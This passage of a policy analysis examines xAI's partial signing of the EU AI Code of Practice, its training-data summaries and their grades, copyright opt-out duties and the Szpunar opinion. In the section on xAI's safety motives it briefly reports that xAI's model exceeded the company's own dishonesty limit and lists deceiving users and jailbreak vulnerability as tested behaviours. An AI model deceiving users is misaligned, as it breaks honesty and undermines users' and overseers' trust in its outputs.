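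xAI can therefore name datasets when it chooses to. Naming these four cost it little, because they are standard collections for speech research that any competitor can download. Some of the wording that xAI added to the Grok summary in August appears almost unchanged in the voice summary two weeks earlier, so it seems to have revised its standard answers in late July, just before the Commission's powers to fine providers began.

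### The models without a summary

xAI released at least five other models between August 2025 and July 2026, and none has a known summary.

| Model | Date of release or model card | Known summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | None |
| Grok 4.3 | By July 2026 | None |
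| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 (EU market) | 8 July 2026 |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 29 July 2026 (EU market) | 29 July 2026 |

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for training-data summaries from xAI and five other well-known developers and found none, as they reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). In March, the same researchers wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had failed to publish any. By December, their scoreboard listed only two summaries for xAI, those for Grok 4.5 and the voice model.

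The dates when the five earlier models reached the EU market are harder to establish, because providers state that date in the training-data summary and these models have none. They probably reached it at or near their general launch, since access through an API or an app is enough to count. The evidence is strongest for Grok 4.3, because xAI named it in a field reserved for models available on the market.

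Whether xAI is late depends on how the five models relate to its older ones. A model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 apparently were, needs no summary until August 2027. Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so a version that xAI built from Grok 4 could share that later deadline. A version that xAI trained from scratch would have needed a summary when it entered the EU market, and that summary would now be overdue. xAI has not published enough about how it developed the five models to determine which case applies.

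Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might stretch the deadline by presenting new releases with names like "4.5" as mere updates. xAI did not do this with Grok 4.5.

Companies that signed the whole Code were late as well. Open Future pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all launched new models in the EU since August with only brief descriptions of their training data. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. xAI published its summary on time for at least one model, Grok 4.5.

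### How researchers score the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues built the most detailed scoring method. They divided the template into individual pieces of information and wrote 242 checks, such as whether the provider names its crawler. A summary gets one point for a sufficient answer, half a point for a partial one and nothing for a poor or missing one. The researchers weighted each check from 1 to 25 by importance.

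The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* combines the results into two grades. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. A score of 80 percent earns a B+, and 60 percent earns a C+. A C, which the *Methodology* describes as "marginal", means 50 to 60 percent.

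The first test covered the only five summaries the researchers could find in January 2026. Apertus scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Three others scored above 80 percent for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 percent for transparency and 25 percent for usefulness, but Microsoft had not labelled that document as the legally required summary.

The method has weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and they count optional fields as if they were mandatory, so a summary can lose points without breaking the law. One person scored each summary and another checked the result, which is less reliable than two independent scores. The method also favours models with simple training data. A provider that used no crawler skips the checks on crawling, while xAI was subject to every group of checks because it used every type of source.

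AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a larger review published when enforcement began, gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, so xAI's failure to do so was typical.

The reviewers singled out xAI for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material in its answer on illegal content, months after users had made such images with Grok. xAI's general description of filters and classifiers could cover that material, but the omission is striking given how Grok had been used. The answer was essentially the same in the August version, which came five days after the review.

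#### Where xAI and the signatories fall

By 2 December 2026, the researchers had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The table shows the grades for selected companies.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias | All of it | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | No | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Amazon | All of it | 1 | C+ | C+ |
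| Google | All of it | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | All of it | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | All of it | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | All of it | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | All of it | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Grok 4.5 got a C for both transparency and usefulness, and the voice model got a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. Those grades put xAI level with Mistral or slightly above it, and ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic on usefulness. The scoreboard does not show which version of the Grok 4.5 summary the researchers graded.

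xAI did much worse in an earlier, broader comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies out of 100 on how open they are about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. xAI shared last place with 14 points, while IBM, which signed the whole Code, came first with 95. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the index, had been vice-chair for the Transparency chapter.

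Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI no points on a question about how it acquires data. The question listed methods such as crawling the web, licensing data and using data from the company's own products. The EU template covers most of the same methods, and xAI answered its questions about them in July 2026, so the law seems to have led xAI to disclose information it had not volunteered.

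#### Whether signing goes with better summaries

Grades barely differ between companies that signed the whole Code and companies that signed none of it. This comparison uses the Commission's September list of signatories and leaves out xAI and two summaries from OpenLLM France, a consortium whose status is unclear.

| | Signed the whole Code | Signed none of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries graded | 39 | 21 |
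| C+ or better for transparency | 24 (62 percent) | 12 (57 percent) |
| C or better for usefulness | 21 (54 percent) | 12 (57 percent) |

The numbers are small, and companies with many similar summaries count several times. Still, signing is unlikely to make a big difference, since the Code does not cover the summary. Openness seems to matter more. Developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, get the best grades whether or not they signed, while most large commercial developers get a C or C+ for transparency.

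Signing has not ensured that companies publish a summary for every model either. The AI Accountability Lab lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but have none, and all 46 come from companies that signed the whole Code. Google has 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. The list includes nothing from Alibaba or Moonshot, two Chinese developers with no summaries on the scoreboard, so the researchers probably looked for gaps mainly among the signatories. The list therefore doesn't show that signatories do worse than other companies, and the absence of Grok 4.1 or Grok 4.20 from it is not good evidence that those models were exempt.

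## Copyright duties without the copyright chapter

xAI must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even though it declined the chapter that sets out what such a policy should contain. It has stated publicly that it respects opt-outs and consults an American list of pirate sites, but it has not named the opt-out signals its crawler obeys. Its complaint that the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" has some force against the AI Act, which seems to cover copying done in the United States. The complaint is weaker against the chapter, because much of the chapter restates conditions already found in EU copyright law.

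### What Article 53(1)(c) requires

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights. Related rights protect people other than authors, such as performers and press publishers. In particular, the provider must identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Act calls an opt-out a reservation of rights, a concept from Article 4(3) of the EU's copyright directive, Directive (EU) 2019/790.

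The duty to have a copyright policy is separate from the ordinary rule against infringing copyright. A provider with no policy would breach the Act even if it had copied only works whose owners didn't mind. A provider could also have a good policy, copy one article it should have left alone, and have to answer to the publisher in a national court. Under Recital 108, the AI Office should check whether a provider has met the duty without going through the training data work by work.

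### The text and data mining exception

Training a model usually means copying works into a dataset, formatting them and processing them (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Copyright owners normally decide who may copy their works, so a developer needs either their permission or a legal exception. American developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. The EU instead has a specific exception for text and data mining.

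The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for that purpose if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Hannes Snellman gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as possible ways to opt out.

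Suppose a local newspaper puts its articles online for free. If it does nothing more, an AI company may copy them for training without asking or paying. The newspaper then adds two lines to its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Google created the name Google-Extended so that websites could refuse AI training and still appear in its search results. Once the lines are in place, Google can no longer rely on the exception for new copies of those articles and needs a licence. The lines have no effect on other companies, so the newspaper must add more for each of them. It could use an asterisk to shut out every crawler, but that would include search engines.

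### The Szpunar opinion on training

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers the training of generative AI. A Hungarian court referred the first such case to it in 2025. In that case, Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and of reproducing them in Gemini's answers. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the company relies on the press publishers' right, a related right over the online use of news publications, and told the court that it claims no copyright in the articles.

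The case may not settle whether developers need licences to train on protected press content, although IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service on intellectual property, wrote after the six-hour hearing that it would. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who gives the Court of Justice of the European Union independent advice before it decides, recommended in an opinion on 3 November 2026 that it leave the training questions unanswered. The Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that the press publishers' right covers.

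Szpunar discussed training anyway, for completeness, and concluded that the exception generally permits it. That conclusion favors developers, though some of their critics argue that lawmakers never meant "mining" to include building a system that can write its own articles. Exceptions to copyright must also pass the three-step test, which requires that they be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably prejudice its owner. Szpunar wrote that the test "does not call for a different interpretation" (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

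Both conditions of the exception still apply, and Szpunar interpreted them fairly strictly. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, the first condition bars developers from collecting from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and from getting around technical barriers. Szpunar accepted both robots.txt and Google-Extended as opt-outs. He thought even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

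An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, though Cornelißen notes that the judges often follow one. They have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment. Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges agree that those questions are hypothetical, they may say nothing about training, which would leave developers with only the opinion for guidance until another case reaches the Court.

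### The chapter's five measures and xAI's substitutes

The Copyright chapter has five measures, which artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises. The table compares them with the law and with xAI's two training-content summaries for Grok 4.5, which are the most detailed public account of how the company handles opt-outs and pirate sites.

| Measure | Does the law already require it? | What the chapter adds | xAI's summaries |
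| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright policy | Yes, the Act does | A single, updated document that assigns responsibility | Do not mention a policy |
| Lawful access, no pirate sites | Largely, as a condition of the exception | A ban on crawling sites that European authorities have identified | Since August, a US list serves as "a signal" |
| Opt-outs | Yes, the Act and the directive do | Named protocols, and information about crawlers | Opt-outs respected, no protocol named |
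| Infringing output | Not expressly in the Act, though output can infringe copyright | Technical safeguards and a ban in the terms of use | Not covered, and the template does not ask |
| Contact point and complaints | No | Both | Postal addresses only |

#### A copyright policy

The Act already requires a copyright policy, so the copyright chapter adds only rules about the policy's form. Signatories put the policy in one document, keep it up to date and decide who inside the company is responsible for it. They are encouraged, but not required, to publish a summary.

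xAI does not refer to a copyright policy in either version of its summary. This is weak evidence about whether it has one, because the Act does not require a provider to publish its policy and the summary is mainly about data.

#### Lawful access and pirate sites

Signatories' crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must skip the persistent copyright infringers on a public list. The EU hosts this list, which draws on findings by authorities in the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

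Most of this follows from the exception, which covers only works that a company can lawfully access. The chapter adds a fixed rule that a crawler must skip a listed site altogether, without any need to decide whether a particular page on it was lawful.

xAI wrote nothing about pirate sites in July. In August, SpaceXAI added that it uses the Notorious Markets list of the US Trade Representative, the American government's trade office, "as a signal when deciding to exclude data from certain websites". It described those websites as ones "recognized as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright", which is very close to the wording of the chapter it had refused.

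The substitute is looser than the chapter's commitment. A signal is only one consideration, so xAI may presumably keep data from a listed site if it sees a reason to. The sentence also refers to excluding data, which could mean filtering it out after the crawler has copied it, whereas signatories to the chapter keep their crawlers off the site. The American list was not made for crawlers either. It includes physical markets and sellers of counterfeit goods, and concentrates on places that matter to American trade. A site that pirates Slovenian schoolbooks could be well known to a court in Ljubljana and never appear on the list.

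The American list may also name sites that no European authority has dealt with, in which case xAI would exclude more than the chapter requires. xAI could make a decent case to the AI Office by excluding any site that appears on either list, but it has not said that it does this.

xAI has made no public promise about paywalls in its summaries either. It describes its crawler as collecting "publicly available internet pages", which suggests that it leaves locked pages alone but does not quite commit it to doing so.

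#### Machine-readable opt-outs

The Act requires providers to use state-of-the-art technology to respect opt-outs, and the copyright chapter specifies which technology. Signatories' crawlers must follow robots.txt under its current technical standard, as well as other widely recognised protocols that result from EU-level consultations. Signatories must also tell rightsholders which crawlers they use and how these treat opt-outs, and let them receive automatic updates. A signatory that runs a search engine must ensure that websites don't lose their place in the search results by refusing AI training.

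The template for the training-content summary asks every provider to describe its measures on opt-outs, including the protocols that it and its data suppliers honour. SpaceXAI's answer, in July, was two sentences long. It said that it respects opt-out signals and gave the example that it does not train on data from X users who have opted out.

That example fits the question poorly because the account holder controls the setting on X, while Article 4(3) gives the work's owner the right to opt out. They are often the same person, but if a fan posts a photographer's picture, the fan's setting determines whether xAI trains on it, and the photographer may not have an account. The answer also didn't explain what the owner of an ordinary website should do.

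In August, SpaceXAI added a sentence about the web. It now respects "instructions that identified crawled content should not be used" to train its generative foundation models. This is an improvement, because it covers websites, but a publisher would still have several questions:

- Does robots.txt count as an instruction? It very likely does, but xAI does not mention it.
- What name should a website put in the file? xAI calls its crawler "xAI Web Crawler" without explaining whether that is the name the crawler responds to.
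- Must the instruction mention xAI? A website might refuse all AI training in general terms, and under the directive that can be a valid opt-out.
- What about data that other companies collected? xAI used public datasets and private data from third parties, and it does not explain how either treated opt-outs.

xAI's crawl for Grok 4.5 lasted two and a half years, and many websites must have added opt-outs in that time. xAI has not said whether it deleted earlier copies of their pages or only stopped making new ones. The law is not clear about which xAI should do.

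Cornelißen mentions a new robots.txt instruction against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. If this instruction becomes standard, the AI Office could reasonably treat it as part of the "state of the art" that the Act requires, and xAI would then need to honour it or explain why its own method works as well.

#### Infringing output

The fourth measure requires signatories to have safeguards against reproducing protected works, both in their own products and in other companies' products. Their terms must also prohibit infringing uses.

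Article 53(1)(c) does not mention model output, but it refers to EU copyright law as a whole. A chatbot that recites a protected novel may well infringe that law, so a copyright policy that ignored output would look incomplete.

The Szpunar opinion also bears on this point, because the part the Advocate General considered relevant to the case is about Gemini's answers. A chatbot that fetches a news article to answer a question is allowed to repeat the facts. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it may infringe the publisher's right if it got past a paywall to reach the article, or if it reuses the wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to prevent it.

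In Like Company's own example, Gemini summarised, on request, an article the company had published about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo recounts that Gemini made up a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, as well as critics who worried about the environment. Szpunar thought the answer probably did not infringe the publisher's right. That right does not protect against inaccuracies such as invented details.

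If the Court agrees with the Advocate General, a provider that takes no precautions with its chatbot's answers will risk liability whether or not it signed the Code. Grok also searches the web when it answers questions, so the reasoning would apply to xAI. The opinion overlaps only partly with the fourth measure, because the chapter mostly concerns works a model memorised in training, while the opinion concerns articles a chatbot looks up.

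xAI's training-content summaries do not cover the subject, and the template has no question about it. xAI could have used the optional field at the end for other information, which it left blank both times.

#### A contact point for complaints

Under the fifth measure, signatories name a contact for rightsholders and accept complaints electronically. They must deal with complaints fairly and within a reasonable time, but may ignore those that are plainly unfounded or repetitive. Article 53(1)(c) requires none of this, so the measure is the clearest case of the chapter going further than the Act.

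xAI's summary gives a postal address in Palo Alto, another for its representative in Tallinn, and a link to its privacy page. xAI does not direct copyright complaints to any of them. The template does not require the summary to include a complaints address, and a company could publish one elsewhere.

### Whether the copyright provisions over-reach

#### Training outside the EU

xAI's best argument is about geography. Copyright is territorial: French law governs copying in France, and American law governs copying in the United States, where xAI presumably does most of its own. Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless states that a provider should comply with the copyright duty wherever the copying behind its model took place. The stated aim is to prevent any provider from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

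A developer could therefore train a model in the United States, comply with American law, and still break EU rules. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so in practice a European opt-out would limit the data the company can use to train the model it offers everywhere. A company could understandably call that over-reach.

A provider could also argue that its copyright policy need not cover copying in California if Union law does not apply to that copying. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and a recital can help to interpret that duty but cannot create a new one by itself.

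The usual reply is that the Act regulates the sale of models in the EU, and a company that dislikes the conditions can stay out of that market. The EU similarly bars the sale of many cosmetics tested on animals, even if the tests took place abroad. The narrow reading would also exclude most of the important models, because the developers with the largest share of the European market train mainly in the United States, and lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that. I think courts are more likely to adopt the recital's reading, but none has ruled on it.

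Szpunar took up a related question, whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU. He discussed it in the hypothetical part of the opinion, where some of the views are provisional, and the Court's press release includes no conclusion on it. If EU copyright law does not apply to training abroad, xAI can more easily argue that a policy for complying with that law can ignore such training. But the question is about who can sue for infringement, and the AI Act could still make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling a model in Europe. Szpunar was clear that, for chatbot answers, EU law "may legitimately regulate the matter" without breaking the principle of territoriality.

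All of this is an objection to the Act, but refusing the chapter did give xAI one advantage, which is that it can still argue that EU law doesn't cover its crawling in the United States. The chapter's crawling rules don't distinguish between servers in Europe and servers elsewhere, so a signatory would find that argument awkward to make.

#### Duties beyond the directive

The second part of the case is that the chapter includes commitments the copyright directive does not require. Article 4 contains no duty to provide a point of contact for complaints or to send out updates about crawlers.

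Biga (2026), an economist, makes an economic version of the argument in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief paid for by Meta, the Code's best-known opponent. He argues that every restriction on data mining trades growth in AI against income for rightsholders, and that copyright still protects creators at the output stage even where training is free. He would expect larger economic gains from an exception with no opt-out, but he accepts the EU's opt-out as a balanced approach and wants opt-outs to be standardised and machine-readable. The third measure, the chapter's most important provision, has roughly the same aim, so the brief supports the idea behind it despite Meta's funding.

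The additions are also small. The Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms such as X to handle complaints about illegal content, and xAI could presumably use the same procedure. The rules on crawling closely follow the conditions of the exception, at least as Szpunar interprets them.

The law may require more than the chapter on one point. The chapter focuses on robots.txt and other recognised protocols. If the Court agrees that an opt-out written in ordinary language is valid whenever crawlers can understand it, a company that only checks robots.txt will miss valid opt-outs. AI developers would find it hard to argue that their software cannot read a website's terms of use.

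#### Rightsholders who found the chapter too weak

On 30 July 2025, the day before xAI's post, a coalition of European organisations representing authors, publishers, musicians and film-makers made the opposite complaint. In a joint statement, it called the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for training summaries a missed opportunity to protect intellectual property.

Their dissatisfaction is understandable, because the chapter's rules on lawful access and opt-outs cover crawling but not the other ways developers get data. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would have required signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data they had not crawled themselves had been collected in line with robots.txt. The final version has no such measure. This is a substantial gap for a model like Grok 4.5, which was trained partly on public datasets and data bought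 from third parties.

An opt-out in robots.txt also covers only the website where it is posted. The local newspaper in the earlier example can block crawlers from its own website, but it has no control over a copy of its article that a reader pastes on X. The complaints procedure gives a rightsholder a reply, but no right to payment and no way to have a work removed from a trained model.

Rightsholders have trouble even finding out whether a company ignored them. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar's answer is the training-content summary that the AI Act requires. But xAI's summary names no website except X, so a newspaper cannot use it to find out.

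The rightsholders' objections do not prove xAI wrong, since a text can be too strict in one place and too lax in another. But the rightsholders specify what is missing, while xAI has never identified a copyright measure it considers excessive. Based on public information, xAI's charge of over-reach is plausible for the Act's effect on training abroad and for the complaints procedure, but not for lawful access and opt-outs, the two measures that most affect what goes into a model.

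### What xAI would have to show the AI Office

In August 2026, when it sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, the AI Office may have asked xAI to prove that it meets Article 53(1)(c). The sentences in the training summary would not be enough to prove this. xAI would have to show that its own measures exist, work, and achieve what the Act requires.

xAI would first need to produce its copyright policy, with its date and the names of the people responsible. The Act does not say that the policy must be in writing, but an unwritten one would be hard to prove. For opt-outs, xAI would need a list of the signals its crawler recognises and the date it began to recognise each. It could support this with records, for example by taking 1,000 websites that had barred AI training by January 2025 and showing from its logs that no page copied from them after that month went into Grok 4.5. If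 any did, xAI would have to explain why and what it did about them.

For pirate sites, xAI would need the list of websites it actually excluded and an explanation of when it overrides the American "signal". The AI Office would probably compare that list with the European one. Third-party data is likely to be the hardest part, because xAI would have to rely on its suppliers' contracts and assurances about how they treated opt-outs, and public datasets may have no supplier to ask.

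For output, xAI could supply the results of tests that try to make Grok recite protected books or song lyrics, showing how often they succeeded before and after its safeguards. It could answer the question about complaints with a contact address and a record of how many it received and how quickly it replied. If it has no complaints procedure, it can fairly point out that the Act does not require one, but it would still have to explain how it learns of opt-outs that its crawler missed.

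xAI may already have sent some or all of this to the AI Office in confidence. Very little of it would need to be secret. Google publishes the name that a website has to block, and a publisher who wanted to refuse xAI could do the same thing in two lines if xAI's summary gave the name to use.

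## How observers read the decision

There is little outside commentary on xAI's decision. Reporters covered it for a day or two, a few policy groups mentioned it in a sentence, and nobody appears to have published a full analysis of why the company signed only one chapter. Most of the commentary appeared before or very soon after 20 August 2025, when xAI published its first safety framework and model card, and the early commentators had only the announcement to go on.

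### The first readings

Journalists gave different impressions of whether xAI had joined the Code or mostly rejected it. Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* described both companies as adhering "with strong reservations". The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added in an update that xAI had "reluctantly agreed to support" the Code. The update quotes xAI's complaints but doesn't mention that xAI was signing only one chapter, so a reader could easily mistake xAI for a full signatory.

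Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025) came closest to interpreting the choice. It said xAI was positioned as a "pro-safety innovator" that resists rules it considers stifling. This is largely how xAI describes itself, and the article was published before there was any evidence of what the company would do.

Officials were more reserved. The Commission recorded the choice and its legal consequence without praising or criticising it. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), an August briefing from the European Parliament's research service, said that not all major providers had "fully signed". It named Meta but not xAI, although "fully" presumably alludes to xAI.

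ALLAI, a Dutch civil society organisation that took part in the drafting, mentioned the decision in one sentence of its *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which restates the legal consequence.

In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, the safety researcher Siméon Campos named xAI as one of the companies "that matter" that had signed the safety and security chapter. The talk is about that chapter, so it barely mentions the two that xAI did not sign.

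Lawyers commented mainly on the Code in general, before xAI had chosen. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, of the law firm William Fry, questioned how voluntary the Code was. They warned of a two-tier system that shields signatories and exposes everyone else to legal risk. xAI ended up in both tiers because it signed only one of the three chapters. If fear of legal risk had been its main motive, it would have signed all three, since the maximum fine is the same for every subject they cover.

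At least five other explanations are possible. Some have support in the commentary, while others are guesses from the circumstances, with no named advocate.

### A sincere interest in safety

The simplest explanation is the one xAI gave, that it supports AI safety and objects to the rest of the code. If that is right, xAI should also have backed safety rules on other occasions and maintained the standard of its own safety work after signing.

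There is some evidence that xAI's decision reflected a sincere concern about safety. In August 2024, Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, even though it would have burdened his own company. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In December 2025, xAI sued California over its training-data law. Musk and xAI therefore treated California's rules much as xAI treated the EU Code, accepting those on safety and resisting those on data.

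xAI's own safety work is less convincing. It launched Grok 4 without a safety report, soon exceeded its own framework's limit on dishonesty, and later stopped publishing such limits.

Still, xAI did more than sign the chapter. In its June 2026 framework, it credits some of its terminology to the chapter in a footnote and sorts the behaviours it tests into three groups: potential for abuse, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks; worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users; and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as hacking (xAI, 2026). xAI would have had less reason to rewrite its framework around the chapter if it saw its signature as an empty gesture.

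xAI has demonstrably acted on its signature, but its motive is uncertain. The rewrite took effect about a month before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, so fear of enforcement could explain it as well as concern about AI risks could. The best evidence of concern is Musk's support for SB 1047.

### Avoiding copyright promises that could be used in court

xAI may have refused the Copyright chapter because a rightsholder could later use its promises against it. No named observer appears to have argued this about xAI, but it is a natural suspicion.

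Signatories make their commitments to the Commission, so a publisher probably couldn't sue xAI just for breaking the Code, but it could use the commitments as evidence. Suppose xAI had promised to obey robots.txt, and its crawler then copied a newspaper that had blocked it. The newspaper could show the court that xAI knew about this kind of opt-out and had agreed to respect it. Without the promise, xAI can more easily argue that the opt-out was invalid.

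If this explanation is right, xAI would likely refuse the Copyright chapter and stay vague about opt-outs in public. It did both, and its training-content summary still doesn't mention robots.txt. But vague summaries are common among providers, including those that signed all three chapters, so xAI's vagueness is weak evidence for this explanation.

Google signed the Copyright chapter while the Hungarian publisher Like Company was already suing it over Gemini, which is evidence against the explanation that xAI declined to sign the chapter because of the risk in court. Google's lawyers evidently thought the benefits of signing outweighed that risk, although xAI's lawyers may have advised differently.

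The explanation also does not easily account for xAI's refusal to sign the Transparency chapter, because most of the documentation that chapter covers goes in confidence to the AI Office or to developers. A broader version, in which xAI wanted to avoid any new commitment about its data, fits both refusals and the Californian lawsuit, but it is still a guess. It would be much more credible if xAI argued in court that it had never accepted the Copyright chapter's standards, but xAI is not publicly known to have done so.

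### A signature that cost little

xAI had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, so perhaps the chapter added little to what it already had to do. ALLAI supports part of this explanation. It argues that the Code's frameworks and model reports "effectively formalise existing industry practices", and gives Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies as examples.

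A study on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, looked for such precedents. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in a draft of the safety chapter. They stress that a matching passage does not prove legal compliance. The draft had sixteen safety commitments, compared with ten in the final version.

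*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary AI Frontiers published two days after the Code, singles out the safety chapter for advancing practice and predicts that it will push companies toward safer behaviour.

Both views can be right, because companies' existing safety practices differed. A chapter modelled on the practices of Anthropic and OpenAI requires little change from them, but more from xAI, which had just released a frontier model without a safety report. The argument from existing practice therefore applies less to xAI than to its competitors.

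There are reasons to think that signing required little of xAI. The law already bound xAI to the systemic-risk duties, so signing added only what the chapter requires beyond the AI Act. The chapter also leaves some of the hardest judgments to the company. ALLAI objects that providers define their own risk tiers, decide which risks are acceptable, and can avoid outside evaluation by declaring a model "similarly safe" to an existing one.

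Writing after enforcement had begun, Martino Lena (2026) made a related criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. The criticism concerns providers in general, but for xAI it means that signing the chapter left the company considerable control over the standard it would have to meet.

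The low burden of signing may explain why xAI was willing to sign the chapter, but something else must explain why xAI wanted to and Meta did not. Meta refused even though it had made the same promise in Seoul and the Oxford researchers had used its safety documents in their study.

xAI may have signed the chapter to get its detailed guidance on the Act's broad safety duties. A company could sign for this reason without caring much about safety.

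### Goodwill after a bad month

After Grok's antisemitic posts and the criticism of Grok 4's release in July 2025, xAI may have hoped that a safety commitment would improve its reputation with regulators and customers.

The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so the timing of xAI's decision would fit any motive, including a wish to recover from its scandal. Google, which had no comparable scandal, announced its decision only a day before xAI did.

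Of the five explanations, the idea that xAI signed to gain the Commission's goodwill has the least evidence. A company trying to win over the Commission would hardly call parts of its law "profoundly detrimental to innovation" in the post announcing its signature. It would also have had good reason to publicise the signature later, for instance when the Commission began investigating X over sexualised images in January 2026, but xAI has said very little about the signature since the announcement. If xAI did hope for goodwill, signing didn't prevent that investigation.

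### A protest against EU rules

xAI's post also reads like a political statement. American officials had been attacking European regulation for months. According to Jackson (2025), in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, Vice President Vance criticised "excessive regulation" at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. On 18 July, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe. xAI used the same word about the copyright provisions thirteen days later.

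Europeans made such complaints too. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, listed the AI Act among the "onerous" barriers to innovation. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral, the French developer, was among the companies that asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. Mistral then signed the whole Code, so a company could oppose the Act's timetable and still want the legal benefits of signing.

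A company that mainly wanted to protest would more likely have refused to sign any of the Code, as Meta did. By signing one chapter, xAI allowed the Commission to present it as a participant. xAI also didn't visibly campaign against the Code after the post.

xAI has sued California over its training-data law and Colorado over its AI Act, which suggests that it dislikes certain kinds of regulation wherever they come from. The post was plainly a protest, but that doesn't explain very well why xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

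### Meta, Google and xAI compared

The three companies made overlapping complaints about the EU rules and then did three different things.

| | Meta | xAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapters signed | None | Safety and Security | All three |
| Main public complaints | Legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act | Harm to innovation and over-reach on copyright | Departures from copyright law, slower approvals and exposed trade secrets |
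| Subjects on which it must justify its own methods | All | Transparency and copyright | None, if it follows the Code |
| White House safety commitment, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Kaplan criticised the Code as a whole, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", so it is unclear which part led Meta to refuse. Meta might have strongly opposed one chapter and been content with the other two, or it might have disliked all three.

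Google signed every chapter despite its complaints, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to rejecting any of them.

xAI's choice reveals more because it separated the subjects. It acted on its complaint about copyright, giving up the easier way of proving compliance, whereas Google complained and signed. It also accepted the longest and most detailed chapter, which Meta did not. Outsiders can therefore tell that xAI thought the Code's terms worth accepting on safety and not worth accepting on transparency and copyright.

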